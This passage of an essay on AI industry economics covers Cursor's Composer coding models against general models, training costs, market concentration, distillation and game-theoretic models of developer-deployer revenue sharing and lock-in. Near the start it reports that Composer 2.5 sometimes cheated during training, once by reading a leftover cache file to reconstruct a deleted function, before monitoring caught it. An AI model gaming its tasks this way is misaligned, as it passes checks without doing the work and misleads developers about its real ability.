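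The gain on CursorBench may be larger because its tasks are closer to what customers ask for. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and comes with a much shorter description. But the gain may also be larger because Cursor wrote the test and trained the model to suit the kind of work in it.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it started from the same copy of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2, so any improvement must have come from Cursor's own training. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For some of these, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by using a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Cursor caught these cases with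 monitoring tools, but they show that a rising training score by itself is weak evidence of better engineering.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, found that the improvement varied by test. Scores rose from 12% to 47% on a difficult set of coding problems, but only from 64% to 66% on Terminal-Bench and from 69% to 72% on questions about code. Cursor itself reported a rise of 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench.

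Cursor says on its *Composer* page that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 went into its own training, which would make its share more than five times Moonshot's. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from each company, but it does make "deployer" a poor description of Cursor, which by this point was doing much of a developer's work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the company has not disclosed the data it used for that training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain depended on private data from its product.

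### Does the advantage last?

On one view, general models absorb whatever specialists gain. Moonshot's next release after Kimi K2.5 directly tests this view, because it shows what Cursor could have had by waiting. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports the scores for that release.

| Model and source of the score | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | 47.3% | 65.1% |
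| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | 50.8% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2, reported by Cursor | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K2.6, reported by Moonshot | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Composer 2.5, reported by Cursor | 69.3% | 79.8% |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Composer 2 on both tests, and Composer 2.5 scored higher than Kimi K2.6. The harnesses differ, and gaps of three points may mean little. Even so, a single release erased the specialist's lead over its base developer's general models, and Cursor had to keep training to stay ahead.

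Later results favour the general models more clearly. On CursorBench 3.2, Cursor's own test, its specialist model Composer 2.5 scored 56.1% for accuracy, compared with 60.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 70.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. General models also lead on the harder version 4.1, where Cursor ranks Google's Gemini 4 Neon first at 65.4%.

The opposing view is that deployers keep an advantage through private data, their own evaluations and their knowledge of how people work. Federico Cassano of Cursor makes a similar argument about the model itself in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He argues that a model's weights can hold only so much, so a company that devotes all of them to one job can get better work from a cheaper model. Sequoia is an investor with an interest in such companies. The strongest evidence for specialisation is on cost. Cursor's Composer 2.5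 averaged $0.44 per task on CursorBench 3.2, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $2.81 at a setting that matched Composer's score. Kimi K3 cost $2.70 at the setting that scored 60.8%, and Fable 5 cost $17.32 at its best.

That saving looks less impressive beside GPT-5.6 Luna, a small general model that scored 56.8% for $0.82. These costs are what customers would pay at published prices, and Cursor sets the price of Composer. A lower price is evidence that Composer is cheaper to run only if Cursor isn't accepting a lower margin.

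Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, take the case for specialists further. They propose that software should send each request to the most suitable of thousands of models, with separate "judge" models assessing what each does well. They argue that specialists are easier to repair, because a narrow task has clearer right answers and a fix in one model cannot damage the others. Most of the group work at Martian, which sells this kind of routing, and the paper argues its case without new measurements. Quirke and colleagues attribute customers' preference for using one model for everything to convenience, but the CursorBench results suggest another reason, that the general model is often better.

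Private evaluation seems to me too important to treat as a minor part of the deployer's contribution, even where its own model loses.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Cursor's staff noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched programmers' reactions to new models, so they built CursorBench. One of its tasks consists of an error report and the word "fix". A company with a test like this can tell which supplier's new model is worth buying, and it keeps that ability when it changes supplier.

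But such knowledge can leak into a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and released it in July 2026. It scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, far above Composer 2.5, at $1.51 per task. Cursor discloses that the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok an advantage of unknown size.

The evidence suggests that whether general or specialist models do better depends on the type of knowledge involved. Specialist training on material that general developers can also get, such as published medicine or public code, tends to give a short lead or a lower price. Its advantage should last longer when the data stays inside an institution, as with hospital records, though Lang1 has not yet been tested against several generations of newer general models. Workflow knowledge also gives a lasting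 advantage, but a deployer can apply much of it through the harness without training a model.

Cursor's decisions suggest that the base model matters. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026, and Cursor (2026) named access to computing power for building stronger models as a main benefit of the deal. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor's next model would have no open-weight base and would use 10 to 20 times the computation of earlier ones. The company also meant it to work beyond coding. By 30 November Cursor had become Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the part it kept was the agent harness that had made it popular.

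## Why do so few organisations train the largest models?

Few software companies have an owner like SpaceX, with its own data centres, and without one the costs of training a large model are hard to bear. A developer pays for training before it has sold anything, and pays the same amount whether customers go on to use the model a thousand times or a trillion. Each use then costs comparatively little. If $F$ is the cost of training, $c$ the cost of running the model for a million tokens, and $q$ the number of millions of tokens that customers use, then

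$$\text{average cost per million tokens} = \frac{F}{q} + c.$$

Suppose training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. Over 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 to the cost of each million, for an average of $11. Over 1,000 trillion tokens, it adds only $1, and the average falls to $2.

If customers want 1,000 trillion tokens in all, one developer can supply them for $2 billion. Two developers splitting the market equally would spend $3 billion, and ten would spend $11 billion, because each has to pay $1 billion for its own training. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. A monopoly isn't necessarily desirable in such a market, because a lone developer with costs of $2 per million tokens might charge $10. If a rival then entered and brought the price down, customers would save far more than the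 second training run costs.

The advantage grows when one model serves many kinds of work. Korinek and Vipra (2024) call these savings economies of scope in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market. If ten fields, from law to travel planning, each need 100 trillion tokens, ten separate $1 billion models would average $11 per million tokens. One shared model would average $2, plus the cost of adapting it to each field. This is the extreme case, since specialist models such as the hospital's Lang1 are usually much smaller than general ones and cheaper to train.

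Real developers don't get all of this advantage, because models age quickly. Every leading model in Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 comparison had been released or updated within the previous three months. A $1 billion model that rivals overtake after 250 trillion tokens has an average cost of $5 per million tokens. Running models is also expensive in total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's costs, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on computing for training and research. Size therefore matters somewhat less here than it does for ordinary software such as a word processor, which costs almost nothing to copy.

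### What a training run costs

Published estimates of training costs differ mostly because they count different things. The narrowest estimates cover only the computing for the final run, which produces the released model. Korinek and Vipra cite $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

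The cost of the largest training runs has grown tenfold since early 2023, about doubling each year. Korinek and Vipra cited a faster historical trend, a factor of 3.09 a year, and noted that if it simply continued, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Growth has been slower since then, although the estimates cover only some models and may have missed more expensive runs. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which is still plausible.

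Developers spend most of their money on working out what to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and only 9.6% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese developers had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. A newcomer with $500 million could perhaps pay for a run like OpenAI's, but it would first have to work out what to train, and it would need researchers, whose pay made up 29% to 49% of development costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study.

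Owning the machines costs even more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), which would cost about $72 billion at that price. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore own very little of their hardware and rent the rest. Renting is also expensive. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

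### Korinek and Vipra's argument

Korinek and Vipra argue that a few companies also have the best access to compute, data and talent. High costs alone would not keep the number of developers small if anyone with money could buy what they needed.

One reason is the compute that training requires. Researchers have found regularities across many models, called scaling laws, that predict how performance improves with the amount of computation used in training. These make a bigger budget a fairly predictable investment, so companies that can spend more have a reason to do so. The market for the chips used in training is even more concentrated than the market for the models. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to one estimate from early 2024.

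High-quality public text is running short, which makes private collections more valuable. Google can train on YouTube, and Elon Musk's xAI on posts from X. Korinek and Vipra cite a study which found that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, so a newcomer finds less on the open web than the first developers did. Synthetic data can fill some of the gap, but generating it takes computation, which favours the same companies.

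Researchers prefer to work where they can use the most chips and have good colleagues. A new developer often has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders, and training new experts takes years. Universities have lost many of the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Korinek and Vipra also discuss the danger that the market will tip, meaning that one firm's lead reinforces itself until rivals give up. Digital platforms went this way after the early 2000s. Many firms entered and lost money for years, and the one or few that survived earned very large profits. Some of the causes are weaker for foundation models. People gain little when someone else joins ChatGPT, whereas a social network is useless without other members. User data can improve a model, but it isn't the main source of improvement, and lagging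 firms can catch up if more data soon stops helping much. But habit still discourages customers from switching.

The number of developers that the market can support also depends on whether sales grow as fast as the cost of building a model. In the earlier example, suppose customers pay $5 per million tokens for 1,000 trillion tokens. After running costs, $4 billion is left, enough to pay for four $1 billion models. If the cost of a model triples while that $4 billion only doubles, the resulting $8 billion pays for only two $3 billion models. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or sales would grow faster. So far, sales have kept up. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined revenue rate grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

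Their most distinctive worry is a feedback loop in research. If a developer's best model helps it build the next one faster, a small lead could become a large one. Anthropic appears to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that this loop is its core business plan and that the company will lose to rivals without it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI itself was responsible for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

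$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress is only 1.46 times as fast. If the compute available for experiments also doubles, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli's correction weakens the idea that a developer can pull ahead with a clever model alone, but it doesn't help small developers much, because they are also short of compute.

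Korinek and Vipra's remaining concern is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into Gmail. Such a company can avoid paying suppliers' profit margins, which may lower prices, but it can also deny rivals an input they need. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle OpenAI".

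### Why the market has not tipped

The same paper contains good evidence against an imminent monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two answers without knowing, in effect, which company they are choosing. Its scores work like chess ratings. The probability that model A beats model B is

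$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so OpenAI's answer would win about 55% of the time. Against xAI's and Anthropic's models it did only slightly better. The original GPT-4, at 1,186, would lose about 71% of the time to its own successor.

OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra describe the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of the next unit. In the example above, the price would fall towards $1 per million tokens, and nobody would recover the $1 billion. This competition benefits customers but may not last without investors willing to fund losses, so Korinek and Vipra consider it compatible with later concentration.

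Customer spending was much more concentrated than test scores. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of the generative AI market and Microsoft had another 30%, mostly through OpenAI's models. But by mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, which is strong evidence against the view that the first successful firm keeps the market.

### Ties between cloud companies and developers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority studied these ties early. Its September 2023 report, as Korinek and Vipra summarise it, proposed principles for keeping the market open, including access to data and computing power, a mix of open and closed models, and systems that work together. In its 2024 update, the authority described more specific risks. Firms that control scarce inputs might restrict access to them, companies that already dominate consumer or business markets might distort the choice of models,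 and partnerships among the leading firms might extend their power.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, the commission's staff wrote that the deals could reduce other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for a developer to change cloud supplier, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a developer that may also be its competitor. The staff did not find that any of the companies had broken the law.

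The UK authority had decided by March 2025 that none of the three partnerships qualified for a merger investigation. The test in merger law is whether one company has gained enough control or influence over another, but a developer can depend heavily on a cloud company that doesn't own it.

The financial ties have since grown. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade. But exclusivity has become less of a problem than it looked in 2024. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although it competes with both. Having several suppliers protects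 a developer if one cuts it off, but a ten-year spending commitment still makes it expensive to leave a supplier.

A developer can also have limited control over the chips that run its models. When customers use a model through a cloud partner's service, the developer earns money from the chips but, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, may be unable to move them to research.

### Measuring concentration

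Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It adds the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots + s_n^2.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and four equal firms score $4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500$. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms.

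Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used this index to compare the layers of the AI supply chain. Where a data source groups small firms together, the calculation treats each firm's share as negligible, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

| Layer | What the index measures | Index | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | Models released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
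| Frontier model usage | Activity on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Market shares, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Market shares, 2025 | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market shares, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market shares, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Market shares, 2025 | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
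| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Countries' shares of production, 2025 | 9,804 | 1.0 |

By this measure, concentration rises steeply from models towards raw materials. Three companies with a combined 63% of the cloud computing market account for most of its index. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, the chips used for most training, but one firm has about 86% of that market, and its share alone would add 7,396 to the index.

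A high concentration index among upstream suppliers doesn't necessarily raise the price of a model. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds about a tenth of a percent to that cost. The danger is that supply might stop altogether, as it did when China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. If that happened, even a developer with plenty of money would have to wait for chips.

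The figure of 490 is a misleading guide to who can train the largest models because it counts releases. A small model counts as much as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that releases several models is counted several times. The sample includes 164 models for 2025, far more than competed for first place that year.

Measuring usage gives more weight to models that people choose, but OpenRouter's data covers only one service, which software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. It attracts people who like to compare prices and switch, and it doesn't include someone who uses the ChatGPT app or a bank with a direct contract. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, but cheap models can process many tokens without earning much. *The finances of AI* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms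 at only about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total.

The market therefore looks much more concentrated when measured by revenue. In mid-2026, annualised revenue was over $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic, according to You and Bye. The rest of the market, made up of many small firms, would have to earn about $75 billion in total before the index fell below 1,800. The revenue figures also depend on accounting methods. Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% before 2026.

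Model releases are much more concentrated by country than by developer. Grouping the 2025 releases by country raises Akimitsu's index from about 490 to roughly 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%. The provisional figure for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but is based on only 23 models. Customers may have many companies to choose from while governments in almost every country depend on developers in China and the United States.

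For the largest models, the distribution of compute seems more informative than the number of releases. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates each developer's capacity in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 1.74 million at OpenAI to 615,000 at SpaceXAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory in between. The group is small, but no single company has far more capacity than all the others.

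### What pulls the other way

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half. A well-funded newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest, but it would have to compete with other customers for it. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. In a shortage, companies with long-term contracts or their own data centres have an advantage that a newcomer cannot quickly match.

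More efficient algorithms and cheaper chips make it easier to stay close behind the leaders. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a task that cost $1,000 would cost $77 a year later and about $6 the year after that. This makes it much harder to keep profiting from any one model. It does less to increase the number of developers at the frontier, because leaders use the same improvements to get more from their larger budgets.

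Late entrants can succeed. xAI had the third-ranked model on Korinek and Vipra's leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. Its rise shows that the market was open to someone willing to spend enough, though xAI also benefited from its founder's wealth and its close relationship with X. MiniMax and Z.ai are better examples of cheap entry. MiniMax's yearly research computing cost about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's, and Z.ai's about a twenty-third, although the periods don't match exactly and neither company was at the frontier.

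Companies that follow the leaders can save money by learning from publications, rumours and the behaviour of finished models. Denain and Wu reason that followers who do this should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, if its video models were excluded. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

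Distillation is the most disputed way of catching up. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. Anthropic also named DeepSeek and Moonshot, with smaller totals. Anthropic sells the model that these companies allegedly copied, so it is an interested party. Evidence about Z.ai is weaker. Testers found that its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but a model could learn to do that from AI-written text on the web.

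Developers care about distillation because it can be cheap. If each of the 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the resulting 26 billion tokens would have cost roughly $260,000 at $10 per million, OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o. That is less than 0.2% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing. Pretraining uses tens of trillions of tokens, so distillation on this scale could supply good examples for post-training but could not replace the rest of the work. The number of exchanges does not measure how much ability MiniMax gained from them.

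Distillation has a mixed effect on concentration. It gives customers more models to choose from soon after a leader makes an advance. But it also lets followers benefit from experiments the leader paid for, and a leader that expects this may invest less or restrict access to its best models. Followers still depend on others to build the next model worth copying.

### Public compute and competition remedies

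In 2021 the Stanford group proposed shared public computing as a remedy. Korinek and Vipra suggest that funding for university researchers, such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, could also slow the movement of talent into industry. Neither proposal would easily produce a public rival to the leading developers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for American semiconductor research and manufacturing. If $50 billion were spent entirely on data centres, at $38 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 1.3 gigawatts, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

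Many governments could afford a smaller programme, on the scale of MiniMax's $141 million a year. It would let universities train models some way behind the frontier, repeat developers' experiments and study how defects arise. But if governments rented the machines from the largest cloud companies, the money would strengthen those firms, as Whittaker warned in 2021.

Competition law is better suited to regulating contracts than to lowering the cost of training. Regulators can use it to limit exclusive deals, stop a cloud company from using a developer's confidential information, or review a takeover. Korinek and Vipra describe several "acquisitions-by-proxy", including Microsoft's $650 million licensing deal with the start-up Inflection AI, after which Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff. They argue that authorities need stronger powers to act before such deals, since undoing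 one later doesn't return the people or the ideas. But splitting a leading developer in two would mean paying for two training programmes. Many of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain are abroad or under state control. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law has little reach there and that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy.

Common standards for APIs seem to be the least burdensome of Korinek and Vipra's proposals. They would make it easier for businesses to switch models, and nobody would have to build a new one. Another proposal would treat a dominant model like an electricity network and require its owner to offer similar customers the same terms. That becomes more attractive if one developer does come to dominate the market, but regulators would have to decide which customers are similar and which uses a developer may refuse. The European Union's Digital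 Markets Act already places similar duties on large platforms. However, a company must first meet the Act's criteria for three years, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in less time than that.

Requiring companies to share user data could help smaller developers, but it conflicts with privacy law. Making them publish model designs and research results would reduce the cost of catching up, but it would also spread any dangerous abilities that came with them. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to give up some competition if future models pose severe risks.

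## How do developers and deployers divide the returns?

A developer that has spent a billion dollars on training has to earn it back from customers, many of which are companies that build their own products on the model. How the developer and these deployers divide the revenue also affects how good the products are, because a smaller share gives a deployer less reason to improve its product and the developer less reason to build a better model. Economists study problems like this with game theory, working out what each party would choose if it anticipated how the others would respond.

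### Bargaining over a share of the revenue

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a game between a generalist, which builds a model, and a specialist, which adapts it to a particular field. The two first agree that the generalist will receive a fraction $\delta$ of the revenue and the specialist the rest. The generalist then invests in the model and brings its performance to $\alpha_0$. The specialist raises this to $\alpha_1$, which determines the revenue, $r(\alpha_1)$. Each side's profit is its share of the revenue minus its own costs, $\phi_0$ or $\phi_1$:

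$$U_G = \delta\, r(\alpha_1) - \phi_0(\alpha_0), \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r(\alpha_1) - \phi_1(\alpha_1;\alpha_0).$$

In a simple case, revenue equals final performance, and each side pays $x^2$ to add $x$ units of performance, so its marginal cost is $2x$. Each side invests until its marginal cost equals its share of each extra unit of revenue. The generalist, whose share is $\delta$, therefore adds $\delta/2$, and the specialist adds $(1-\delta)/2$. With equal shares, each adds 0.25 and revenue is 0.5. Each side then receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

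If the specialist gets only 20% of the revenue, it adds 0.1 and makes a profit of 0.09, while the generalist adds 0.4 and makes 0.24. The product is as good as before and revenue is still 0.5, but combined profit falls from 0.375 to 0.33. This is because the generalist now makes most of the improvements, and each one costs it more than the last.

The generalist would earn even more, 0.25, if it kept all the revenue. But a specialist that gets nothing has no reason to accept the deal, and in the two-player game there is no product without the specialist, so the generalist has to offer it a share.

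Each side's share depends on how the two bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would have without a deal. In the simple case, neither side has anything without a deal, so Nash's rule gives equal shares. If the specialist could earn 0.1 by using another supplier's model, the rule would raise its share to about 60%. Laufer and colleagues treat rules like this as standards for a reasonable agreement, and don't claim that companies follow them.

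A generalist may also want to share revenue when nobody forces it to. If the specialist can improve the product at half the generalist's cost, a generalist that could dictate the terms would give up a third of the revenue, because the specialist's extra effort would raise revenue from 0.5 to 0.67 and the generalist's profit from 0.25 to 0.33. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies write iPhone software and takes part of what customers pay for it.

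### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

A general-purpose model can serve many fields, but adapting it is more worthwhile in some than in others. In Laufer and colleagues' terms, a specialist is a contributor if it improves the model before selling it, a free-rider if it sells the model unchanged, and an abstainer if it turns the deal down. Its choice usually depends on whether its share of the revenue from the unimproved model would cover its costs, and whether a small improvement to that model would bring the specialist more money than the improvement costs.

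Suppose the generalist's model has a performance of 0.4 and a specialist keeps 20% of the revenue. Selling the model unchanged brings the specialist 0.08, or 0.03 after it spends 0.05 connecting the model to customers' systems. If each unit of improvement costs 0.3 but adds only 0.2 to the specialist's revenue, the specialist free-rides, selling the model unchanged and earning 0.03. If an improvement instead costs the square of its size, as earlier, small improvements are cheaper, so the specialist raises performance by 0.1 and earns 0.04.

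Higher connection costs make the choice harder to predict. With squared costs, the best improvement raises the specialist's profit by 0.01. If connecting the model costs 0.085, the specialist would lose 0.005 by selling it unchanged but earns 0.005 by selling the improved version, and so contributes. At a connection cost of 0.1, even the improved version loses money, and the specialist abstains. A regulator or investor would need to know the whole cost curve to tell these two cases apart, because in both the unimproved model loses money and a small improvement adds more revenue than it costs.

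Most of the deployers that Pan and colleagues interviewed had not changed their models' weights, but that doesn't make them free-riders. In the game, a deployer contributes by investing in the product's performance, which includes writing good prompts and building tools around the model.

A specialist gains less bargaining power from threatening to walk away when there are many fields, because the generalist would lose the revenue from only one of them. The generalist could still reach deals in the others, and its model would still get built.

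The basic game also leaves out the generalist's choice of how much access to give, which *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds. In this version, a more open model is cheaper to adapt, but the specialist pays more of the cost of running it and the generalist has less opportunity to charge for it. A generalist with a weak model often opens it partway so that specialists will improve it. A generalist with a strong model tends to keep it closed because the model can earn money without specialists' improvements. Regulators can reward openness by exempting sufficiently open models from a penalty, but the model's starting performance determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of "open" would change the generalist's decision.

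### Lock-in through learning

In both of these games the specialist deals with one generalist, once. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study what happens when a rival developer arrives later. In the November 2026 version of their model there are two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sets a fee $w_1$ for each unit of use and a degree of openness $\eta_1$, which covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as access to weights. The deployer then decides how much effort $Q_1$ to put into adaptation. More effort makes a better product, which people use more, so $Q_1$ also stands for quality and for use. If the deployer earns $\theta$ per unit of use, its profit in the first period is

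$$(\theta - w_1)Q_1 - \frac{cQ_1^2}{1+\eta_1},$$

where $c$ sets the general cost of adaptation. A lower fee or more openness leads it to invest more.

In the second period a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between them. Staying has the advantage of experience. The deployer's staff have learned where the incumbent's model tends to fail and which instructions work, and this divides the cost of adapting it again by $1 + kQ_1$, where $k$ measures the strength of learning. Switching has an advantage too, because anything the incumbent published, such as evaluation tools or training code, may also work with the rival's model. This divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by $1+\eta_1$. If the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when

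$$kQ_1 \geq \eta_1.$$

Lock-in here needs no exit fee or restrictive contract. The deployer stays because it would have to learn too much again.

The incumbent has three strategies. With Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness, which makes the rival's model more expensive to adapt. With Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is fairly open.

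Xu and colleagues illustrate the strategies with $\theta = 5$, $c = 1$, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and openness from 0 to 1.5. Full openness cuts the cost of reaching a given quality by 60%. The table applies their formulas to one value of $k$ for each strategy.

| | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of $k$ where the incumbent prefers it | Up to 0.192 | 0.192 to 0.237 | 0.237 to 0.267 |
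| Value of $k$ in the rows below | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.41 |
| Adaptation effort, first period | 3.13 | 1.69 | 5.42 |
| Adaptation effort, second period | 14.06 | 7.63 | 13.55 |
| Supplier in the second period | Rival | Incumbent | Incumbent |
| Incumbent's total profit | 7.8 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Deployer's total profit | 35.5 | 19.3 | 42.7 |

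As learning becomes stronger, openness first drops sharply and then recovers. The results of Harvest don't depend on $k$, so at $k = 0.21$ the incumbent could still have earned 7.8 by choosing Harvest and opening its model. Choosing Defend instead earns it about 0.2 more but leaves the deployer worse off by more than 16. This loss of openness is a more serious consequence of lock-in than a high fee, which the incumbent also charges under Harvest.

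### When compulsory openness lowers welfare

A law requiring full openness would solve this problem with Defend but can make things worse with Dominate. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of the profits of both developers and the deployer and the benefit to users.

At $k = 0.26$, the incumbent would choose openness of 1.41 without any law, so requiring 1.5 has little direct effect on the cost of adaptation. But it makes the rival attractive enough that the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. With no future revenue to protect, the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period adaptation falls from 5.42 to 3.13. In the second period the deployer moves to the rival, whose model is now slightly cheaper to adapt, and the deployer's effort rises from 13.55 to 14.06. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, so it falls overall from 158.7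 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

The trap is a weak argument against openness rules in general. In this example it appears only when $k$ is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the analysed range. At $k = 0.21$, where the incumbent would otherwise choose Defend, the same law raises welfare from 57.9 to 154.2, a gain more than six times the largest loss in the trap.

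The trap also depends on the deployer's experience being almost useless with another model. Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting past use lower the cost of adapting the rival's model too, with strength $\hat{k}$. The deployer is then harder to keep, so the incumbent gains less from charging a low fee to build up the deployer's experience. In the example, the incumbent never chooses Dominate if $\hat{k}$ is above about 0.018, and the trap disappears once $\hat{k}$ exceeds 0.0048. The trap also requires $k$ to be near 0.26, so it survives only if experience is less than about a fiftieth as valuable with the rival's model as with the incumbent's.

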